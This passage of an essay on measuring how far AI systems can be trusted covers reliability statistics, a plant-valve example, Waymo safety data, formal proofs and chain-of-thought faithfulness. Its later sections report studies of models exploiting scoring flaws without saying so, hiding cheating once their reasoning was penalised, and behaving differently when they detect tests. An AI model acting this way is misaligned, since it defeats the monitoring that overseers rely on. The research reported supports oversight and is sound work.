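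Suppose again that the AI gets 50 of the plant's 500 new requests wrong. An assessor with an AUROC of 0.81 ranks the requests by how likely the AI is to fail, and an engineer reviews the 100 it ranks as most likely to be wrong. If the assessor's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, those 100 will include about 30 of the 50 errors. The AI would still be wrong on 5% of the other 400 requests. To bring that down to 1%, the engineer would have to review more than 400 of the 500. An assessor this good would help the plant decide what to review first, but it would not justify leaving most of the new requests unreviewed.

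Assessors can also miss demands that no rubric covers. ADeLe applies to language models and leaves out images, robotics and much of navigation. If the right answer depended on a scanned drawing of the pipework, an assessor that rated only the text might predict success with high confidence. ADeLe also doesn't cover conduct, such as whether an AI will change settings without being asked. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of the paper's secondary authors, describes as future work an extension to propensities, meaning what a model tends to do as opposed to what it can do. A new version of the AI also needs a new profile.

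### Profiles for jobs, and a measure of jaggedness

A company could rate its own tasks with the same rubrics, but Prunty and colleagues consider this impractical for most jobs because employees would have to rate a huge number of tasks. In August 2026 they proposed instead asking people how important each of 18 general capabilities is to their work. Experts in a field are poorly placed to predict what an opaque AI can do, but they know what their own work involves, and that work changes much more slowly than AI does.

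Researchers collected ratings from 410 employees in six occupational fields and built capability profiles of six AI systems. They combined the two to score how well each system suits each activity. The systems' strengths varied more between capabilities than between model families, which suggests that choosing the right task may matter more than choosing the right supplier. Different kinds of work relied on many of the same capabilities.

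The ratings measure how much a capability matters, but not how much of it the job requires. Suppose ten capabilities matter equally and an AI scores 5 on nine of them and 1 on the tenth. Its weighted average is 4.6 out of 5, which looks excellent, but the AI will fail if the job needs a 3 on the tenth. The 18 capabilities also leave out specialist skills such as sizing a relief valve. Prunty and colleagues present the scores as a way to choose which uses to pilot, not as a replacement for a pilot.

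Google DeepMind researchers have proposed measuring jaggedness itself. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare a model with people on each task using

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation,

and cap the result at, for example, 3 in either direction so that one vastly superhuman skill does not dominate. The values of z make up the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index.

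In the paper's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 on AIME, where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, giving a z-score of 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41%, compared with a human average of 64.2%, for a z-score of −1.02. Together these give an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tasks, but mostly on the puzzles, so its index fell to 0.91. Two tasks are too few to measure how jagged either model is, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic, and the paper leaves the measurement to future research.

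The result also depends on which tasks go into the profile. Morris and colleagues discuss basing it on cognitive abilities, practical skills or the tasks people actually use AI for. The list of cognitive abilities is short, but an AI that does well on tests of them may not do well at real work. Practical skills are easier for users to interpret, but one catalogue lists about 14,000 of them.

Whichever list they choose, the index measures how uneven a model's abilities are, so it doesn't show where the model is weak. A model that is equally bad at everything, relative to people, has an index of zero. The profile is more informative, but a high z doesn't guarantee a low error rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about two standard deviations above the human experts on AIME and still got 12% of the questions wrong.

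### Whether the AI knows when it is likely to be wrong

The AI itself may have useful information about its chance of success. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level of confidence.

Good calibration is not enough, because operators also need the AI's confidence to be lower on the requests it gets wrong. The plant's AI is right on 99.4% of all requests, so if it reported 99.4% confidence every time, it would be perfectly calibrated over the year. But the operators could not use its confidence to find the new requests, on which it is right only 90% of the time.

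The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. Another is to show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and use the probability it assigns to "true". A third is to look at the length of its reasoning, since models tend to write more when a question is hard for them.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of how often models guess when they do not know the answer, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Their firm, Artificial Analysis, has since removed questions that had become too easy, and the current version has 3,000. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as

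wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

In October and November 2026, the firm reported rates for leading models that ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50%, also at maximum effort. The rate can also vary with the effort setting, as Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

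The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions that a model does not get right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, about 12% of its answers are wrong. Since it does not get 21% of the questions right, its hallucination rate is about 57%. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, but it would be useless.

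The hallucination rate is also an imperfect measure of guessing. A lucky guess counts as a correct answer, and a wrong answer counts as a hallucination even if the model had good reason to be confident. The rate is most useful to an operator as a measure of how often the AI will give some warning when it lacks the answer. An AI that guesses in 59% of such cases gives a warning or a partial answer in the other 41%. These figures come from factual questions, though, and may not hold for valve calculations.

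Companies may count something quite different in their own hallucination rates. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than GPT-6.2 Astra, in September 2026 with a stated hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within hours. OpenAI also changed the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said it had made fixes so that the published numbers were its best estimates. A buyer would learn very little by comparing the 2% with another firm's 4% or 59%.

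### Answering only when confident

In selective answering, a company lets an AI answer questions when it is confident and sends the rest to a person. Raising the required confidence usually lowers the error rate on the questions the AI answers, but the AI then answers fewer of them. If the plant's AI were well calibrated on every kind of request, the operators could set the required confidence at L/(G + L).

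Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, used the length of a model's reasoning to measure its uncertainty on 500 of the hardest questions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They sent the questions with the longest reasoning to a hypothetical human expert. Sending the expert 7.5% of the questions cut Qwen3 235B's error rate from 3% to less than 1%. DeepSeek R1's error rate fell from about 6% to 3% when the expert received 20% of the questions, and most of that improvement came from the first 7.5%.

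For Qwen3, 7.5% is about 38 of the 500 questions. The model originally got 14 questions wrong, and it got fewer than five wrong among those it still answered, so about ten of the errors must have been among the 38. Long reasoning was therefore a good warning sign, although the model would have answered most of the 38 correctly.

Zellinger and Thomson assumed that the expert answers instantly and never makes a mistake. If the expert got 20% of the 38 questions wrong, that would add seven or eight errors and cancel most of the gain. This is plausible, since the questions that are hardest for a model may well be hard for people too. The gain depends on the expert's error rate on those questions, which could be much higher than their usual one.

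The method also failed for OpenAI's o3, whose accuracy did not improve when it passed on the questions with the longest reasoning. Zellinger and Thomson speculate that the way OpenAI optimised the model's reasoning caused this. All three models are now old, so their error rates are not a guide to current models. But the contrast between them is a good reason to retest a confidence signal on each new model before relying on it.

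At the plant, selective answering would prevent an accident only if the AI was less confident about the dangerous request than about ordinary ones. But an AI that applies the old product's calculation to a new product may answer quickly and without hesitation, because it has done that calculation hundreds of times. The plant could instead use its production schedule to decide when to review requests. Whenever it started making a new product, an engineer would review every request from that part of the plant until there was a separate record of the AI's work on that product.

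## How much testing and past use can prove

The rarer the AI's errors need to be, the longer the engineer has to keep reviewing requests about a new product. A short run of correct answers rules out a high error rate, but showing that errors are very rare takes an enormous number of correct answers.

### The rule of three

Suppose the AI has the same unknown chance, e, of making an error on each request, and that errors are independent. The chance that it handles n requests without an error is (1 − e)^n. To find how high e could plausibly be after a clean run, statisticians ask which error rate would produce a run that good only 5% of the time:

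(1 − e)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is very close to −e, so

e ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a system handles n requests without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 requests without an error, the bound is 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million requests without an error, or 300 years at 10,000 requests a year. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. If one error occurs in the n requests, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

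The 95% confidence level describes the test, not the probability that this particular AI is good enough. An AI with an error rate above 0.3% would complete a test of 1,000 requests without an error less than 5% of the time. But if a developer tested 100 versions that all had an error rate of 0.3%, about five would make no errors, and the developer could release one of those.

To work out how likely the AI is to keep succeeding, the operators also have to say what they believed before the test. A common starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every success rate s between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n successes, the chance that the next m requests also succeed is

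∫ s^(n+m) ds / ∫ s^n ds = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After 1,000 clean requests, the next one has a 99.9% chance of succeeding, but the chance that the next 1,000 all succeed is only 1,001/2,001, or about even. For a 99% chance of a whole year without an error, the plant would need about 990,000 clean requests, or 99 years of them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the equivalent result for running time. If all anyone knows about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another t.

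Even odds may be acceptable for some tasks. On the same assumptions, the expected number of errors in the next 1,000 requests is about one, which is fine for drafting emails but not for work where a single error could cause an explosion.

### What the test has to include

At the plant, the AI's true error rate is 0.1% on familiar requests and 10% on new ones, but the manager does not know this. The table shows the probable results of three tests.

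| Test | Error rate | Expected errors | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 familiar requests | 0.1% | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 requests in the real mix | about 0.6% | 6 | 0.3% |
| 30 new requests | 10% | 3 | 4% |

A manager who tests only familiar requests has more than a one in three chance of seeing no errors. The manager would then conclude, by the rule of three, that the error rate is at most 0.3%. That limit is correct for familiar requests, but the overall error rate is twice that limit, and the rate on new requests is more than 30 times that limit. A test of familiar requests that found one or two errors would be almost as misleading.

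Testing the AI on the real mix of familiar and new requests nearly always exposes some errors, but the overall accuracy would hide its weakness on new requests unless the manager counted those separately. Thirty new requests would probably be enough to reveal the problem, which could not show up in a test of familiar requests even if there were a thousand of them.

If the AI were good at new requests, handling 300 of them without an error would show that its error rate on them was below 1%. The plant receives that many in about seven months. But those 300 would have to be representative of the new requests still to come, and requests about one product may reveal little about requests for the next product.

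### When failures must be extremely rare

Some aircraft systems are required to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

In another 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to this kind of standard. If a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, it will run for about 10 billion hours on average before it first fails. That is more than a million years of testing on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000 computers.

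Correcting errors as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find. In data that Littlewood and Strigini present from a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A correction can also introduce a worse fault, and only another long period without failures can show that it has not.

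Systems that people use rarely but can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to the same standard would take about 1.3 years. The plant's AI may be such a system, because it handles only 27 requests a day and many copies could run test requests at once. But somebody also has to know the right answer to each request. If an engineer needed 20 minutes per request, checking three million answers would take a million hours, or roughly 550 working years.

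Looking back on the problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but that the results were only as good as the simulation and the method of checking the answers. They also say they did not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since this depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget.

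The plant would not need such a reliable AI if it added a safeguard that does not depend on the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding AI with simpler systems, because they consider it infeasible to understand an AI's inner workings well enough to make up for the limits of testing. The plant could use ordinary software to block any valve setting above the pressure the vessel can withstand. If this blocked 99% of the AI's dangerous approvals, an AI error rate of one in 10,000 would give a combined rate of one in a million. Showing that would take about 30,000 clean tests of the AI instead of three million, plus good evidence that the safeguard works on the kinds of error the AI makes.

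### Giving credit for other evidence

Test results are rarely the only evidence about a system. Its developers may have proved parts of it correct, or built similar systems that worked well. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to count such evidence without exaggerating it. The assessor only has to state a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the error rate is at or below some target, rather than say how likely every possible error rate is. The method then uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

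For a clean record, the least favourable case is that if the system misses its target, its error rate is only just too high, since that is hardest to detect. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove a result from which the number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence is approximately

n = [ln 19 − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (e₁ − e₀).

Here θ is the assessor's confidence, before testing, that the error rate is at most the target e₀, and e₁ is the error rate the test has to rule out. The 19 appears because 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1.

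Zhao and colleagues apply this to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it was at least as safe. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million miles, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

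Strong evidence from elsewhere therefore reduces the testing needed in this example by about three-quarters. If the plant's manager had equally strong grounds for confidence, showing an error rate below one in a million would still take about 750,000 error-free requests, or 75 years. The assessor also needs a good reason for the 90% figure, which Zhao and colleagues suggest could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The figure would be much harder to justify for an opaque neural network on its own.

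### Assumptions that often fail for AI

The formulas assume that every trial adds new information. Suppose the 1,000 test requests are 50 requests with 20 slightly different versions of each, and for each request the AI gets either all the versions right or none. The test is then worth only 50 trials, and the upper bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to cases where one failure makes another more or less likely, but assessors still have to judge how likely such dependence is.

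The formulas also assume that the conditions of use stay the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a driverless car that has driven safely through the winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 clean traffic scenarios in winter provide only as much evidence as about 120 in summer. The plant has even less reason to rely on an old record when it starts making a product that gives off gas, because the new conditions may well be more dangerous.

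Developers also change their models, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested. The old version's record may still count as evidence if there is good reason to think that the new version is no worse. Suppose a driverless car has completed the 69 million clean miles in the example above, and its developer then updates the software. According to Zhao and colleagues, an assessor who is certain that the update is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original version needed because the assessor had strong independent grounds for confidence in the original but not in the update.

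Testers may not recognise a failure. If they notice only a fraction d of errors, a clean record over n requests gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 3/(dn). Reviewers who catch 20% of the AI's errors could see none in 1,000 requests when the true rate was as high as 1.5%. If they never notice a certain kind of error, no amount of testing can put an upper bound on how often it occurs.

Poor records cause similar problems. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that can intervene when a driverless car is about to do something dangerous. If the records show that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. Sometimes it is unclear whether the monitor was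 right. If it makes the car brake and no crash follows, someone has to work out whether the car would otherwise have crashed.

An AI may behave differently when it detects a test. If it misbehaved only when it did not detect a test, and it detected 98% of tests, then only about 20 of 1,000 clean tests would be informative. The upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in real use would be about 14%.

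The plant can reduce this problem by having an engineer recheck a random sample of real requests, chosen only after the AI has decided them. The AI cannot detect which decisions the engineer will check, because nobody has chosen them yet. The plant would have to hold back every approval until the engineer had finished, or some dangerous changes could take effect before the check was done.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

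A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a request it handles safely once may still produce a harmful answer on the thousandth try. Researchers can use this variation to estimate failure rates that ordinary testing would miss.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely each test request is to produce a bad answer, then extrapolates from the riskiest ones. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests produces a bad answer once in 10⁶ attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, and the method assumes it will do so with each further tenfold increase in requests, to 2.67 at 10,000 and 1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would therefore produce a bad answer once in 10¹·⁷⁸ attempts, or about 1.7% of the time.

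The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for these requests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method did so 72% of the time. An error of a factor of ten is large, but a developer can still use the forecast to spot a problem before it appears. The method assumes that the test requests come from the same mix as requests in real use.

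Another approach is to make failures more common on purpose and then correct the estimate to account for this. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and is 10,000 times as likely as the original to give each of those answers. The original model's rate is then one in 100,000, and 500 samples from the altered model are enough to estimate it.

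In their experiments, this took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly. They also showed that a single try can miss a lot. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Small changes in wording also had a large effect. One model had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a particular request, but a 19% chance with the riskiest of 25 rewordings.

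Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internal settings, which a company that rents an AI usually lacks, and relies on another AI to recognise harmful answers. Its estimates can also become very unstable if the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original does produce (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) find that existing methods can be systematically wrong about the rarest failures, or put their probability at zero. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and devote more of the effort to unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

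None of this would help much with the plant's main problem. When the AI applies the old product's calculation to a new one, it may make the same mistake on every attempt. The mistake is rare only because requests about the new product are rare. If the testers have none of those requests, they have nothing to extrapolate from.

### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars probably have the best safety record that any AI has gained through use. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. That 95% reduction means about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

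This is strong evidence because the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Waymo compiles the comparison itself, but US regulators require it to report crashes involving injuries, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. It also adjusts the human figures for where in each city its cars drive.

The improvement varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Both figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The comparison leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles, and the cities involved have little snow. It also combines many versions of the software, so it is better evidence about Waymo's cars in general than about the latest version.

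Waymo does not yet have enough miles to draw a separate conclusion about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal events over the same distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo would need slightly more miles, because the rule of three requires 275 million. But human drivers in Waymo's areas have a serious crash about every five million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would have been enough to show an improvement. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week can cover that distance quickly.

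The safety of self-driving cars is unusually easy to measure. A serious crash is obvious when it happens, and police records show how often human drivers have one. The cars repeat much the same task many times, and one crash usually harms only a few people, so a company can start small and expand as the record grows. Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version of this policy called confidence bootstrapping, in which each stage of safe operation supports a cautious prediction about the next.

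Advice and research produce far fewer outcomes that can be counted. Someone who follows bad financial advice may lose money years later, when it is hard to tell whether the advice or bad luck was to blame, and there is usually no record of how they would have done with a human adviser. A research result may be the only one of its kind, and an error in it may go unnoticed until someone builds on it. The plant is somewhere in between. Accidents there are too rare to count, but engineers can recalculate a sample of the settings and count how many were right.

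## Checking the answer or following the reasoning

An engineer can check an AI's valve setting by recalculating it, without knowing how the AI reached it. Many answers can be checked this way. A sudoku, for example, can take an hour to solve but a minute to check. Where no such check exists, people can try to judge the reasoning instead, either by reading what the AI writes as it works or by examining the network that produced the answer.

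### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before it. In Lean, the most popular one among mathematicians, someone writes a statement and its proof in Lean's language. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps and passes them to a small core program called the kernel. The kernel accepts a step only if it is an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem, or if it follows from accepted steps by one of a fixed set of rules.

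Suppose an AI is proving that the sum of two even numbers is even. It writes the numbers as 2a and 2b, then shows that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is twice a whole number. The kernel checks that equation against a theorem about multiplication that it has already accepted. If the AI had written 2ab instead of 2(a + b), the kernel would have rejected the proof, even if every other step were correct. The result is the same whether the AI found the steps by insight or by trial and error.

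The reader still has to trust the kernel. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a false proof. Xena, Kevin Buzzard's blog about mathematics in Lean, acknowledges this in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The usual remedy is to run the proof through other checkers written by different people, since a false proof would then have to exploit a fault in each of them. In April 2026 Lean announced a public benchmark for comparing such checkers.

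Proofs of this kind used to take a great deal of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In 2026 Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic says the proof runs to 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. People wrote none of its mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem, according to Anthropic's technical account.

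Checking such a proof takes no mathematical insight, but it can take a lot of computing power. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory, and he couldn't confirm that the code compiled until Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Proof checkers also change whom mathematicians have to trust. Mathematicians can't verify every result they use, so they tend to rely on authors they know and journals they respect. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that they can build on a formally checked result wherever it was published. This matters more when the author is an AI with no reputation to lose.

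### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with Lean code. The next day it withdrew three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two borrowed from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*.

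None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. This is weaker evidence for Lean than it seems, because 55% of all the manuscripts had none and a single error led to all three withdrawals. The better reason to trust the checked proofs is that a sign error in a formal proof would normally make some step fail the kernel's check.

But the code has to prove the paper's main result. Xena counts 290 theorems in the release that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state that result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. Its main Lean theorem is Corollary 5.4, which is impressive but is not the conjecture. OpenAI never said the code proved the conjecture, but it published the code alongside the papers, and a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might have assumed that it did.

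### What is proved and what is wanted

Even a statement that looks right can be wrong. Buzzard describes a line of Lean that seems to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The line is false because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as meaningful, and only an attempt to prove it would fail.

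A Lean expert would spot that mistake at once, but other statements are much longer. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on over 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Lean's main library. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. When Buzzard wrote, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the most unusual groups.

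He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct, because a mistake in a definition would often make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But a mistake can also make a theorem easier to prove. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that this kind of error causes no visible failure, and the result is a theorem that is true but not the one intended.

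Someone reviewing AI-written Lean code also has to look for shortcuts. The word "sorry" makes Lean accept a missing proof for the time being, and an extra axiom can assume what needed proving. A program can find both in seconds, but checking that the theorem statement matches what people meant still takes someone who understands the subject.

The plant could have the same problem. Engineers might write a formal statement that a valve keeps the vessel below its maximum pressure as long as gas forms no faster than a certain rate. An AI could prove this correctly, but if the rate came from the old product, the vessel could still burst. The mistake from the AI's calculation would now be in the specification, where people might be less likely to look for it because the kernel had certified the proof.

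### What Claude proved about 123 software libraries

Proof checkers suit software because a program's behaviour follows exact rules. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes this as work that previously took experts years. For example, the operating system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years to verify and the CompCert compiler about three, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

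The project started from fuzz tests, which run code on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a formal statement about every input up to a fixed size. Claude then wrote proofs of these statements, which the kernel of the proof checker Rocq checked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, which are places where a test feeds data into a library.

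Each proof guarantees that the compiled test program will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a built-in check that stops the program). The guarantee holds within a mathematical model of the computer that includes the relevant behaviour of Linux. In this model, the program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V chip, with all its code in one file and a fixed amount of memory.

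Testing could never establish this, because there are about 10²⁴ possible ten-byte inputs, and a computer trying a billion of them every second would need 38 million years. The proof covers them all, so nobody has to estimate an error rate from a sample. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one that could make the widely used library libexpat write past the end of its allotted memory. Where Claude had to fix the code first, the proof applies to the repaired version, and someone running the old one has no guarantee.

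Parts of a library that the test never reaches could still crash. The proofs do not cover programs that run several threads at once, load code from separate files or run on faulty hardware. They are also for RISC-V, while most desktop computers and servers use x86 chips. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) says x86 is notably harder to model and announces what his company believes is the first published proof covering a complete x86 Linux program of a common kind.

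More importantly, a program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. A calendar library that puts every meeting on the wrong day would satisfy the no-crash property. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs and says they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To rule them out, someone has to write down what the program should do.

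Sometimes a good description already exists. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its data format. It proved that an interpreter for a small version of the programming language Python matched a formal description of the language. The project then compared this interpreter with the ordinary Python interpreter on over 1.7 million random programs, and the results agreed 99.95% of the time. OpenNET says the differences were known edge cases. The comparison was useful because no proof could show that the formal description matched the Python people actually use.

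A proof about a program also doesn't cover the software the program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz tests on a different, verified version of zlib, which found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that runs Lean programs. The proof did not rule out this error because it covered only zlib.

As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the work is deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. Their company sells help with both, but the OpenAI manuscripts and the zlib bug support their claim.

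### Whether a chain of thought shows the real reasons

Most decisions have no formal specification to check the answer against, so the obvious thing to look at is the AI's written reasoning. That reasoning is useful only if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers call such reasoning faithful, and they usually test for faithfulness by changing something and observing the effect.

In one test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Because models sometimes change their answers at random, the researchers correct for how often the model would have switched anyway.

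In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models six kinds of hint and checked whether their chains of thought mentioned the hints they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, were longer on average than faithful ones, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in six settings where a scoring flaw rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on over 99% of questions, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

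These results may make chains of thought look less useful than they are. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, so its chain of thought may not mention the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) describes tests with hints too complicated for a model to use without writing out its reasoning. When the model used one of these hints, its chain of thought nearly always showed it. At the plant, the word "urgent" could influence an AI without its chain of thought showing it, but the AI would probably have to write out a long capacity calculation.

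In another test, researchers cut the model's written reasoning short or insert a mistake, then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need that part of the text. If the answer changes to match the mistake, it depended at least partly on the text.

Reading a model's reasoning can catch a lot of bad conduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied a model that was learning to cheat on programming tasks. A second AI that read the model's chain of thought caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions and results. But when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that looked like cheating, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. Developers who train a model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning may remove the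 evidence they need to detect its misconduct.

Without that kind of training, models seem to have little control over what they write in their chain of thought. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) tested whether they could follow instructions such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its chain of thought and 61.9% of the time in its final answers. This makes deliberate concealment less of a worry, though later models may have more control.

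Visible reasoning can also mislead the reader, as Mythos 5's invalid excuses for harmful actions could have done. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, but someone still has to judge whether the reasons are good.

The more often a chain of thought reveals a bad reason when there is one, the more operators can learn from a chain of thought that shows none. Suppose 5% of the AI's approvals depend on the urgency note, and the reasoning mentions urgency in a quarter of those cases. If an operator reads the reasoning behind an approval and finds no mention of urgency, the chance that urgency decided it falls only from 5% to 3.8%. If the reasoning mentioned urgency in 95% of those cases, the chance would fall to about 0.3%. The plant could estimate this disclosure rate by submitting the same requests with and without the note and checking how often the reasoning mentions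 urgency when the note changes the decision.

### What interpretability recovers

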